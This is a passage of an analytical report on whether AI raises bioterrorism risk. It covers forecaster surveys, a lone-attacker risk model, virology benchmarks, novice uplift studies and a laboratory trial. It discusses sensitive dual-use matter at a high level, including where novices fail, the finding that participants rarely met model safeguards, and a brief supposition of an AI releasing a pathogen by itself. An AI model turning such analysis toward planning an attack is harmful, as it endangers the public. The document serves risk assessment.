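This also explains why participants who accurately predicted how beginners would do in the laboratory trial still disagreed about the danger. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 most accurate, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. In the first survey, their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak was 0.18%, not far below everyone else's, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

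The panel's median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when participants imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and still only 5% of the others. The median was 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded, close to the 1.25% that the first panel gave for a scenario in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus. By these estimates, ten times as many successful novices would mean only about four times the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a pathogen that spreads.

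But they didn't expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That would be slow progress, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves on biology tests.

The range of risk estimates narrowed greatly in the second round. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial and each other's forecasts brought participants closer to a consensus. Because participants saw both at once, it's impossible to tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from a wish to conform.

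### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Experts and superforecasters were much further apart in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the forecasts about laboratory escapes. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median biorisk expert saw a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 0.8% chance. Their forecasts for human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) were 1% and 0.01%.

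Only 14 of the 80 experts were specialists in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students. These estimates come from a survey at the end of the tournament, which only seven of the specialists completed. The median of seven answers is the fourth highest, so the gap between experts and superforecasters on engineered pathogens depends on one specialist's estimate.

The gap also reverses on a question closer to bioterrorism, which asked how many attacks with biological weapons would each kill more than 100,000 people by 2050. The median biorisk expert forecast zero, both for states and for everyone else. The median superforecaster forecast 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Together, that is about 0.7% a year over 28 years, more than twice the later figure of 0.3%, even though it excludes accidents.

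Oddly, the experts expected no attack with 100,000 deaths but gave a 3% chance to an engineered pathogen killing at least 800 million people. The second question's later deadline may explain some of the discrepancy. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers to the two questions, or may have been thinking of scenarios the tournament didn't ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself.

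Participants also disagreed about which past events to base their estimates on. Most counted only successful attacks of the size in question, which gives a historical rate of zero for most kinds of attack. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where somebody would have used a biological weapon if they'd had one. There is no neutral way to choose between these approaches, and the choice can change an estimate many times over, even before accounting for AI.

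### A model of the lone attacker

Another approach is to break an attack down into steps and estimate each one. Righetti (2025) did this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He looked at attacks by "lone wolves", which he defines as individuals or groups of up to five people who don't take orders from a state or terrorist organisation. He counted only epidemics that killed more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the two surveys.

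In his AI scenario, an AI system enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. If nobody adds new safeguards, the yearly risk in this scenario rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

| Assumption | Without this AI | With this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology who could make a virus | 20% | 40% |
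| Share of 20 million science and engineering graduates who could | 1% | 11% |
| Share of 200 million other people who could | 0.1% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year: doctorates | 0.3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| Would try: graduates | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Would try: others | 0.01 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| **Yearly risk of an epidemic** | **0.15%** | **1.0%** |

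The model multiplies these numbers together, after allowing for attackers who are caught or fail for practical reasons. Most of the increase comes from the graduates, who outnumber people with the relevant doctorate by more than a hundred to one. If a tenth of them learn to make a virus, about two million more people could do it. Hardly any would want to, but a few would be enough to produce the increase.

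Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that graduates and others become twice as likely to try, rather than from greater skill. Without that assumption, his central values would give a risk with AI roughly 40% lower. We know especially little about how many people want to cause an epidemic. Righetti rates the public evidence on this as low, along with the evidence on who could make a virus and on whether an attack would cause an epidemic.

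Some of his evidence is quite indirect. To estimate how long attackers keep trying, he used past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, then checked the result against studies of dieting, gym membership and New Year's resolutions. He estimated that about 8% of those who put in a month of effort would still be trying after a year.

Righetti's 90% range for the risk is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it, so the two ranges overlap. He estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, or to 50,000 if AI also helps attackers find new viruses. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave somewhat lower median risks of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it.

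Righetti co-wrote the first survey and used its participants' answers to help set the values in his model, so the model does not independently confirm the surveys. The estimates are also somewhat hard to reconcile. If lone attackers have a 0.15% chance of causing an epidemic each year, and most such epidemics kill more than 100,000 people, as he assumes, then lone attackers account for almost half of the panels' 0.3%, leaving the rest for states, terrorist organisations and laboratory accidents. That seems a large share for attackers whom Righetti chose partly because they are among the least able to succeed today.

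### Who took part

Of the 46 experts in the first survey, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the researchers had invited about 1,500 people, as the essay *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out, so only 3% took part. The researchers told invitees to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, which probably put off people who don't find the subject important.

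The 2022 tournament had a more obvious problem, because its organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Of its 80 experts, 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that puts a lot of money and effort into preventing global catastrophes. The essay favours a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. They were concerned about engineered pathogens, but slightly more concerned about natural ones. We can't learn much about the field from 13 people either.

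The 0.3% figure is the best available summary of what a few dozen informed volunteers believe. It would be wrong to present it as the view of biologists in general, few of whom have ever had to estimate this risk.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran both surveys, has since asked about AI disasters more broadly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. One question was about the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 5% if it's rapid. The experts' overall estimate for 2030 was 0.3%. That is also the estimated yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, but the AI figure is for a far larger disaster, of any kind, over several years.

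The participants also considered which AI-driven events might kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. They most often mentioned errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. This is consistent with the worries about epidemics, since a risk that causes few of the events with 50 deaths can still cause a large share of those with a million.

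In September 2026 the institute also began publishing weekly forecasts by AI models, including forecasts of biological risks, which it describes in *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute says the best models are now almost as accurate as superforecasters. But that accuracy was measured on questions that have since been answered, and nobody can score a forecast of a rare epidemic in the same way. Comparing the models with human experts doesn't solve this problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that groups of experts disagree so much that the human baseline is itself uncertain.

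## What do experiments show about AI's help to a would-be attacker?

Researchers can measure how much AI improves the work of a person who might misuse it, which forecasters otherwise have to guess, but they can't run an experiment on the chance of an epidemic. The improvement depends heavily on the setting. Novices do far better on written biology questions with AI than with only the internet, and trained biologists write better plans with it. But in Active Site's trial, the only large one in a laboratory, AI did not help more novices finish the main tasks, although it seems to have helped them get further. That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with newer models.

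The experiments differ mainly in how much of an attacker's task they include. A question test covers a few minutes of advice, a planning exercise covers writing a plan, and a laboratory trial covers some of the practical work. Even the laboratory trials leave out obtaining dangerous material, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police.

### The first planning exercises

Early in 2024 the research institute RAND and the AI company OpenAI each published a study of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. RAND had 36 people, some of them experts, write attack plans in teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans and plans written with the other slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models,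 which sometimes refused to answer.

OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The biologists who had AI used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with AI averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with AI averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Models have improved so much since then that we can learn very little about current ones from these results. The biologists' larger gain is still interesting because most later trials tested novices.

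### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known question-based test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, helped make it. The makers wanted to measure practical know-how rather than textbook facts, so they asked virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience for problems from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

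The 68 contributors wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio discarded any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but excludes some material that its makers considered too hazardous.

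SecureBio gave virologists test questions chosen to match their own specialities, and they answered an average of 22.1% correctly. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of the whole test correctly. When SecureBio compared each virologist with the model on the same questions, the model scored higher than 94% of them.

Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that each question in this format has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true statement and no false ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.78 to the sixth power). At 87% per statement, the score would be about 43%. The gap between the experts and o3 may therefore amount to a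 rise from 78% to 87% on single statements, which is a real advantage but sounds less dramatic than doubling the score.

The experts were also at a disadvantage because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. They could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, whom virologists usually ask when an experiment fails. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio suggests that models do well because they have absorbed the views of many specialists. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may sometimes be wrong.

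A high score shows that a model can give good advice when someone who knows the subject has described the problem clearly. A novice may not know which details matter, or may photograph the wrong thing. SecureBio partly accepts this objection but replies that tutorials and the same AI models can help a beginner learn enough to use expert advice.

### Newer tests, and a harder kind of question

Models have continued to improve on tests of this type. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the virology test in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. (A system card is a company's published report on a new model's abilities and risks.) SecureBio has also made a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which a score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that 13 models scored between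 48.3% and 61% on 100 questions from this test.

Models do worse when they have to produce an answer than when they choose one from a list. In 2025 OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about errors in laboratory protocols, removed the choices, and gave the questions to its models and to 19 scientists with doctorates. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below the scientists' median of 42%. The same models had all beaten the average human on virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. These results are more than a year old, so they are better evidence of how question format affects scores than of what models can do now.

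A newer test is closer to the decisions people make in a laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real records of drug discovery and genomics research, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent that proposed a different but sensible experiment could have lost points.

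A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agents had the necessary knowledge. This matters for misuse because an experienced biologist could easily supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the charts and images selected for scientific papers are tidier than what people see in the lab.

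### Novices with AI on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested how much AI models help people, which testing a model alone can't show. They gave novices difficult biology tasks from eight test sets. The novices worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and several AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the researchers estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than accuracy. Its 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole effect.

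Experts without AI had taken four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better on the fourth set, a test of molecular biology, where they scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

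These results come from very few people. Only ten novices took the question tests, all from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science. They alternated between working with and without AI, which is a sensible way to use a small group because it compares people with themselves, but the sample is still small, however many questions each person answered. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the longer computer-based tasks, usually one each. Some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

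AI showed no benefit on only one test set, a long virology task on which the AI group scored 53.4% and the internet group 58.2%. The researchers suspect that they removed much of AI's advantage by giving everyone the key scientific paper instead of having them find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

On most of the tests, the best model alone did better than novices who had several models to help them. On the molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Some participants must have rejected correct answers or failed to ask the right question. The novices were also poor at judging when they were right. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for equally confident people without AI. Such overconfidence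 would be a serious problem in a laboratory, where each mistake can waste days.

The researchers also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears, because participants may not have mentioned every refusal, and many of the questions concern ordinary laboratory methods that there is no reason for a model to refuse to explain.

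### Trained biologists writing plans

AI companies have also tested trained biologists by asking them to write virology protocols, but not carry them out. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with only the internet. The company repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and participants with AI again scored higher than those without it.

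The trial also counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail in practice. According to *Section 2*, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is a clear improvement in a few months, but a plan with four critical failures would still fail. The benefit to an attacker could stay close to zero for several generations of models, then rise quickly once the average plan has one critical failure or none. An attacker who can recognise and correct mistakes would benefit sooner.

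Written trials like these help the companies decide on safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, distinguishes two levels of ability. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower level, which concerns making known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that the model hasn't reached the higher level, which concerns new weapons, because the model's remaining weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

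MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's assessment of the similar Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the lower level as significant help for people with a basic technical background. The laboratory trial in which novices gained little does not necessarily contradict this. Anthropic is deciding which precautions to take and can reasonably assume an ability that nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory, whereas a scientific trial normally assumes no effect until the data show one. Anthropic's models are also more than a year newer than the ones in the trial. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

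The companies choose the tasks, run the trials and decide what to publish, and outsiders can't easily check the results. MCNAIR therefore asked Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to commission independent risk assessments.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so they were probably better prepared than a random member of the public. A computer program assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

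Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers used safe, unrelated materials for the tasks so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous.

The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and didn't teach them to use the equipment. Participants had to choose the materials they needed from a list that also contained useless ones, though they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the groups were assigned, and the internet group then lost access to AI.

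The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers also registered their main question in advance, so they couldn't choose whichever outcome looked best afterwards.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Finished the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
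| Same task, only people who completed the study | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The first row gives the result for the trial's main question. If one person in each group had performed differently, the AI group could have come out slightly ahead. With nine successes in total, the trial can't show which group would have done better in a much larger study.

### What the main result rules out

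The AI group succeeded 0.79 times as often as the internet group (5.2% versus 6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with any value in that range, including 1, which would mean that AI makes no difference.

If the true success rate with only the internet is 6.6%, AI would reduce it to about 1.6% at the lower end of the interval, perhaps because wrong advice wastes people's time, and raise it to about 17% at the upper end. So the main result is compatible with AI greatly reducing a novice's chance of success, not changing it, or more than doubling it. The result does count against very large effects, because the trial would almost certainly have shown it if AI had enabled half of the novices to succeed.

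The p value of 0.759 means that, if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three quarters of the time. It does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect. The result is therefore no evidence that AI helps, but it is not strong evidence that AI doesn't help either.

The underlying problem is statistical power, the probability that a trial will detect a real effect. The researchers planned for 90% power on the assumption that far more people would succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* recalculates the power using the internet group's actual success rate. A trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

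Doubling the odds of success from a 6.6% baseline would raise the success rate to about 12%. This trial would have missed an improvement of that size almost two times out of three. To detect it 80% of the time, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had. Making the tasks easier or giving people more time would be cheaper than recruiting more people, because a trial is most informative when a fair number of participants succeed and a fair number fail.

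### Signs of partial help

The AI group did, however, have a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks (the core three, a pipetting exercise and a measurement task). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts.

None of this is conclusive. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among people who completed the study, and the researchers tested only whether AI improved performance. Testing also for whether it worsened performance would have roughly doubled the p value of 0.025, bringing it to the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also examined four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

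After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main result, which is about completing all three tasks, happens to have the same upper end. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sums up the evidence as "some confidence there was not a large effect".

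The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results, because anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. Still, AI seems to have helped people start tasks and get through the early stages. Some of them might have finished with more than eight weeks, a limit an attacker wouldn't have.

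### Why the novices got stuck

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Text can't easily show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of contamination.

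Some participants made little use of the AI models they had, and four in ten never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. But the researchers didn't find that people who used AI more did better at growing cells. This doesn't prove that using AI more doesn't help, because heavy users may have been the people having the most trouble.

These observations seem to support the view that novices lack manual skill and AI can't supply it. A newer analysis of the same trial suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a co-author at SecureBio and RAND (2026), looks at the task of assembling DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces before starting the laboratory work, and they could do this entirely on a computer.

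In the original data, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right pieces. Only 12 (21%) finished the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The analysts checked people's notebooks and found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the relevant group, 41% succeeded at the laboratory work.

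That 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who made the right choice may also have been more careful or more skilled. But the analysis shows that many participants failed before their manual skill could make a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI models often gave incorrect advice at this stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also better handle badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask.

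The analysis gives a specific reason to expect that a repeat of the trial could produce a different result. But novices with a 2026 model might not do much better overall, because they might choose the right materials and then fail at the next step.

### The missing trials

Apart from Active Site's trial, there is very little public evidence from real laboratories. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, using either an AI model or only the internet. The results favoured AI but weren't statistically significant.

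The pilot had so few participants that its results could hardly have been statistically significant. Even if four out of five people had succeeded with AI and only one out of five without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI about 10% of the time. The pilot was useful for learning how to run such a study, but it can't show how much AI helps.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that AI had overtaken biologists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. It also found that models with access to search and programming tools could increasingly design workable protocols and some of the genetic material that laboratories use. Active Site's researchers class the institute's hands-on work and a study by Anthropic as earlier trials that were either very small or short.

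No published trial has compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without AI, which is probably the most important gap in the evidence. Trained people already have the manual skills that novices lack, so they may need much less help to become dangerous. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, an essay about the Active Site trial, makes this argument for focusing future studies on realistic attackers.

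Active Site checked whether people with more biology experience benefited more from AI when growing cells, and found no sign of it. But everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so the comparison can't show whether AI would help trained biologists more. A trial with trained biologists would also need harder tasks, because AI can't raise their success rate on tasks they would complete without it.

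New tools may make manual skill less important before anyone runs such a trial. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological tools. They recommend further tests of whether agents can also design things with these tools. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the equipment.

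Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built that laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of the equipment failures. The scientists demonstrated it only on DNA and similar molecules, and they didn't measure how much it would help a novice. A user of such a laboratory would need far less manual skill than Active Site's participants did. But the user would need access to it, and its operators could check what people ask it to make.

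## Why do experts still disagree about AI-enabled bioterrorism?

Most experts accept the same experimental results. They disagree about what has kept terrorists from causing an epidemic so far, and therefore about whether AI removes that obstacle. Those who think the obstacle is knowledge have reason to worry about each better model, while those who think it is manual skill, materials or a shortage of willing attackers can stay fairly calm even as models score higher on tests. The historical record is consistent with both views because very few people have ever attempted such an attack.

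### How hard is the laboratory work?

Sceptics argue that a beginner can't do much with written information about biology alone. The epidemiologists Katelyn Jetelina and Claire Dillavou, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), accept that AI speeds up literature reviews and experiment planning. But someone still has to grow and handle the pathogen, and they expect that to remain true for the foreseeable future. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds that nobody knows whether an AI-generated design works until someone has made and tested it.

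In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, answered this argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to follow a whole protocol or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it.

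Those who think basic skills are within reach cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly genetic engineering competition. Nearly all of these people had teachers, equipment and no need for secrecy. The figures therefore show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not how many could learn it alone.

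The estimates help to interpret Active Site's trial, in which about 94% of novices failed to finish the core tasks. Its sessions added up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. SecureBio estimates that this is enough time to learn the manual techniques but barely enough for the rest, so both sides could have predicted a high failure rate.

In their RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio. They argue that people can put most of the necessary know-how into words, and that safety tests that assume otherwise create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training. They also questioned three 2024 chatbots and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

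Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The Norwegian worked with chemicals, which, unlike pathogens, don't die or mutate, and we know about him because he succeeded. Nobody followed the chatbots' instructions in a laboratory, so the study shows only that the advice looked right to experts.

A trial that gave unsupervised novices six months instead of eight weeks would be much more informative. If most of them finished the same harmless tasks, inexperience would look more like something that slows people down than something that stops them. If most still failed even with a current model, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. A trial couldn't settle everything, because SecureBio's argument depends on what the simplest dangerous route involves, and nobody can responsibly publish that.

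### Why have so few people tried?

Some experts think the debate should start with why there is so little terrorism, rather than with skill. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, makes this argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* He says most people don't want to commit terrorism. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

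Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about people who are "malicious (but otherwise average)". In an essay that Transformer quotes, he argues that there may be many of them, and that renting a powerful AI would give them the intelligence they lack. He reasons that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

The two positions differ on how well the behaviour of biologists predicts the behaviour of everyone else. Learning biology takes years, and people who finish usually have a career to lose. An angry person who got the same abilities from a chatbot in a month wouldn't have gone through that filter, so the good record of trained biologists might be a poor guide to what such a person would do.

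Both sides can also cite Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological programme failed even though the cult had money, staff and a trained virologist. But the cult also shows that a group willing to kill strangers at random can exist, and technical mistakes held it back, some of which a good adviser might have caught.

Fifty years without a terrorist epidemic are weak evidence that the risk is low, since a yearly risk of 1% would produce such a run about 61% of the time. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, and says that having so few cases makes it hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people from carrying them out.

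We would learn more from failed attempts than from successful attacks, since there should be more of them. If police began arresting people with no background in biology who were trying to make pathogens with a chatbot's help, anyone who thinks the risk is low because few people want to attack should reconsider. If capable models were widely available for several years without such arrests, that would suggest that willing attackers are rare, though the police would probably miss some.

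### Is a chatbot better than a search engine?

In 2024 many sceptics said that chatbots only repeat information already on the internet. Peppin and colleagues made this case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), concluding from the available evidence that public language models did not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to plan. They cited the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had reached a similar conclusion that January. They also argued that information alone is not enough to cause harm, because an attacker must still make and release a biological agent.

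Jasper Götting of SecureBio disputes the comparison between chatbots and search engines. He told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer to a question and looking for the pieces yourself and probably failing. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can discuss what went wrong in the user's own experiment, which no web page describes.

The evidence since 2024 supports Götting, at least for written work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were more than three times as accurate as those with only the internet. The companies changed their minds too. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of attacks. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had made people 2.53 times as good at tasks related to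 acquiring a biological weapon.

Policy often lags behind such changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, where one participant complained that the research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and had tested models created in 2022.

The second half of Peppin and colleagues' argument has held up better. More information doesn't automatically lead to more attacks, and no study has followed the whole chain from a chatbot's answer to real harm. But AI might also affect parts of that chain outside the laboratory. Götting points out that most tests measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and that researchers know less about the planning and logistics of an attack, where AI agents may already be useful.

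The best evidence on this question would come from a foiled plot. Investigators could read the plotter's chat logs and check whether the AI's answers went beyond what a search would have found, and whether they solved the problems that were delaying the plot.

### Novices, trained biologists or states

Some participants at the June 2025 meeting worried most about chatbots and others about biological design tools, the same distinction Sandbrink drew. These concerns lead to different policies, because a filter that stops a chatbot from teaching beginners does little to stop a professional with a design tool.

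Experts disagree about whether less-skilled or sophisticated actors are the greater concern. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite an Institute for Security and Technology poll of over 100 national security specialists. In it, 70% thought that AI either already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. But most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist. The experts' different professions may explain some of this disagreement.

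The main reason to worry about novices is their number. In Righetti's model, most of the added risk came from millions of science graduates, hardly any of whom would want to attack. Trained biologists are a worry because they need so little extra help. States have the most skill and equipment, but a government that released a contagious virus could infect its own population and provoke retaliation. A state programme might still be dangerous even if the government never chose to release anything, because of the risk of a laboratory accident or theft by an employee.

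AI agents could make these distinctions less useful. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a team at RAND has been studying how agents lower the expertise that biological work requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that tests of either alone would miss. A company testing its chatbot and a university testing its design tool could then both honestly report finding little danger.

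Researchers could give novices, biology graduates and experienced virologists the same AI system and the same difficult but harmless task, then compare how much the AI helped each group. If it helped graduates a lot and novices almost not at all, it would make sense to worry less about the general public and more about who has access to laboratories.

### Can a virus be both deadly and contagious?

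Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally and evaluates AI tools for designing proteins, thinks that biology makes an AI-designed supervirus very unlikely. Belshaw quotes Wilke's essay at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke mainly argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between killing and spreading. Seasonal flu spreads easily and is usually mild because it infects the upper airways, while bird flu infects the lower lungs, so it causes severe disease but spreads poorly between people. To combine easy spread with severe disease, somebody would first have to do basic research that nobody has done, and Wilke sees no reason to believe that an AI could skip the experiments.

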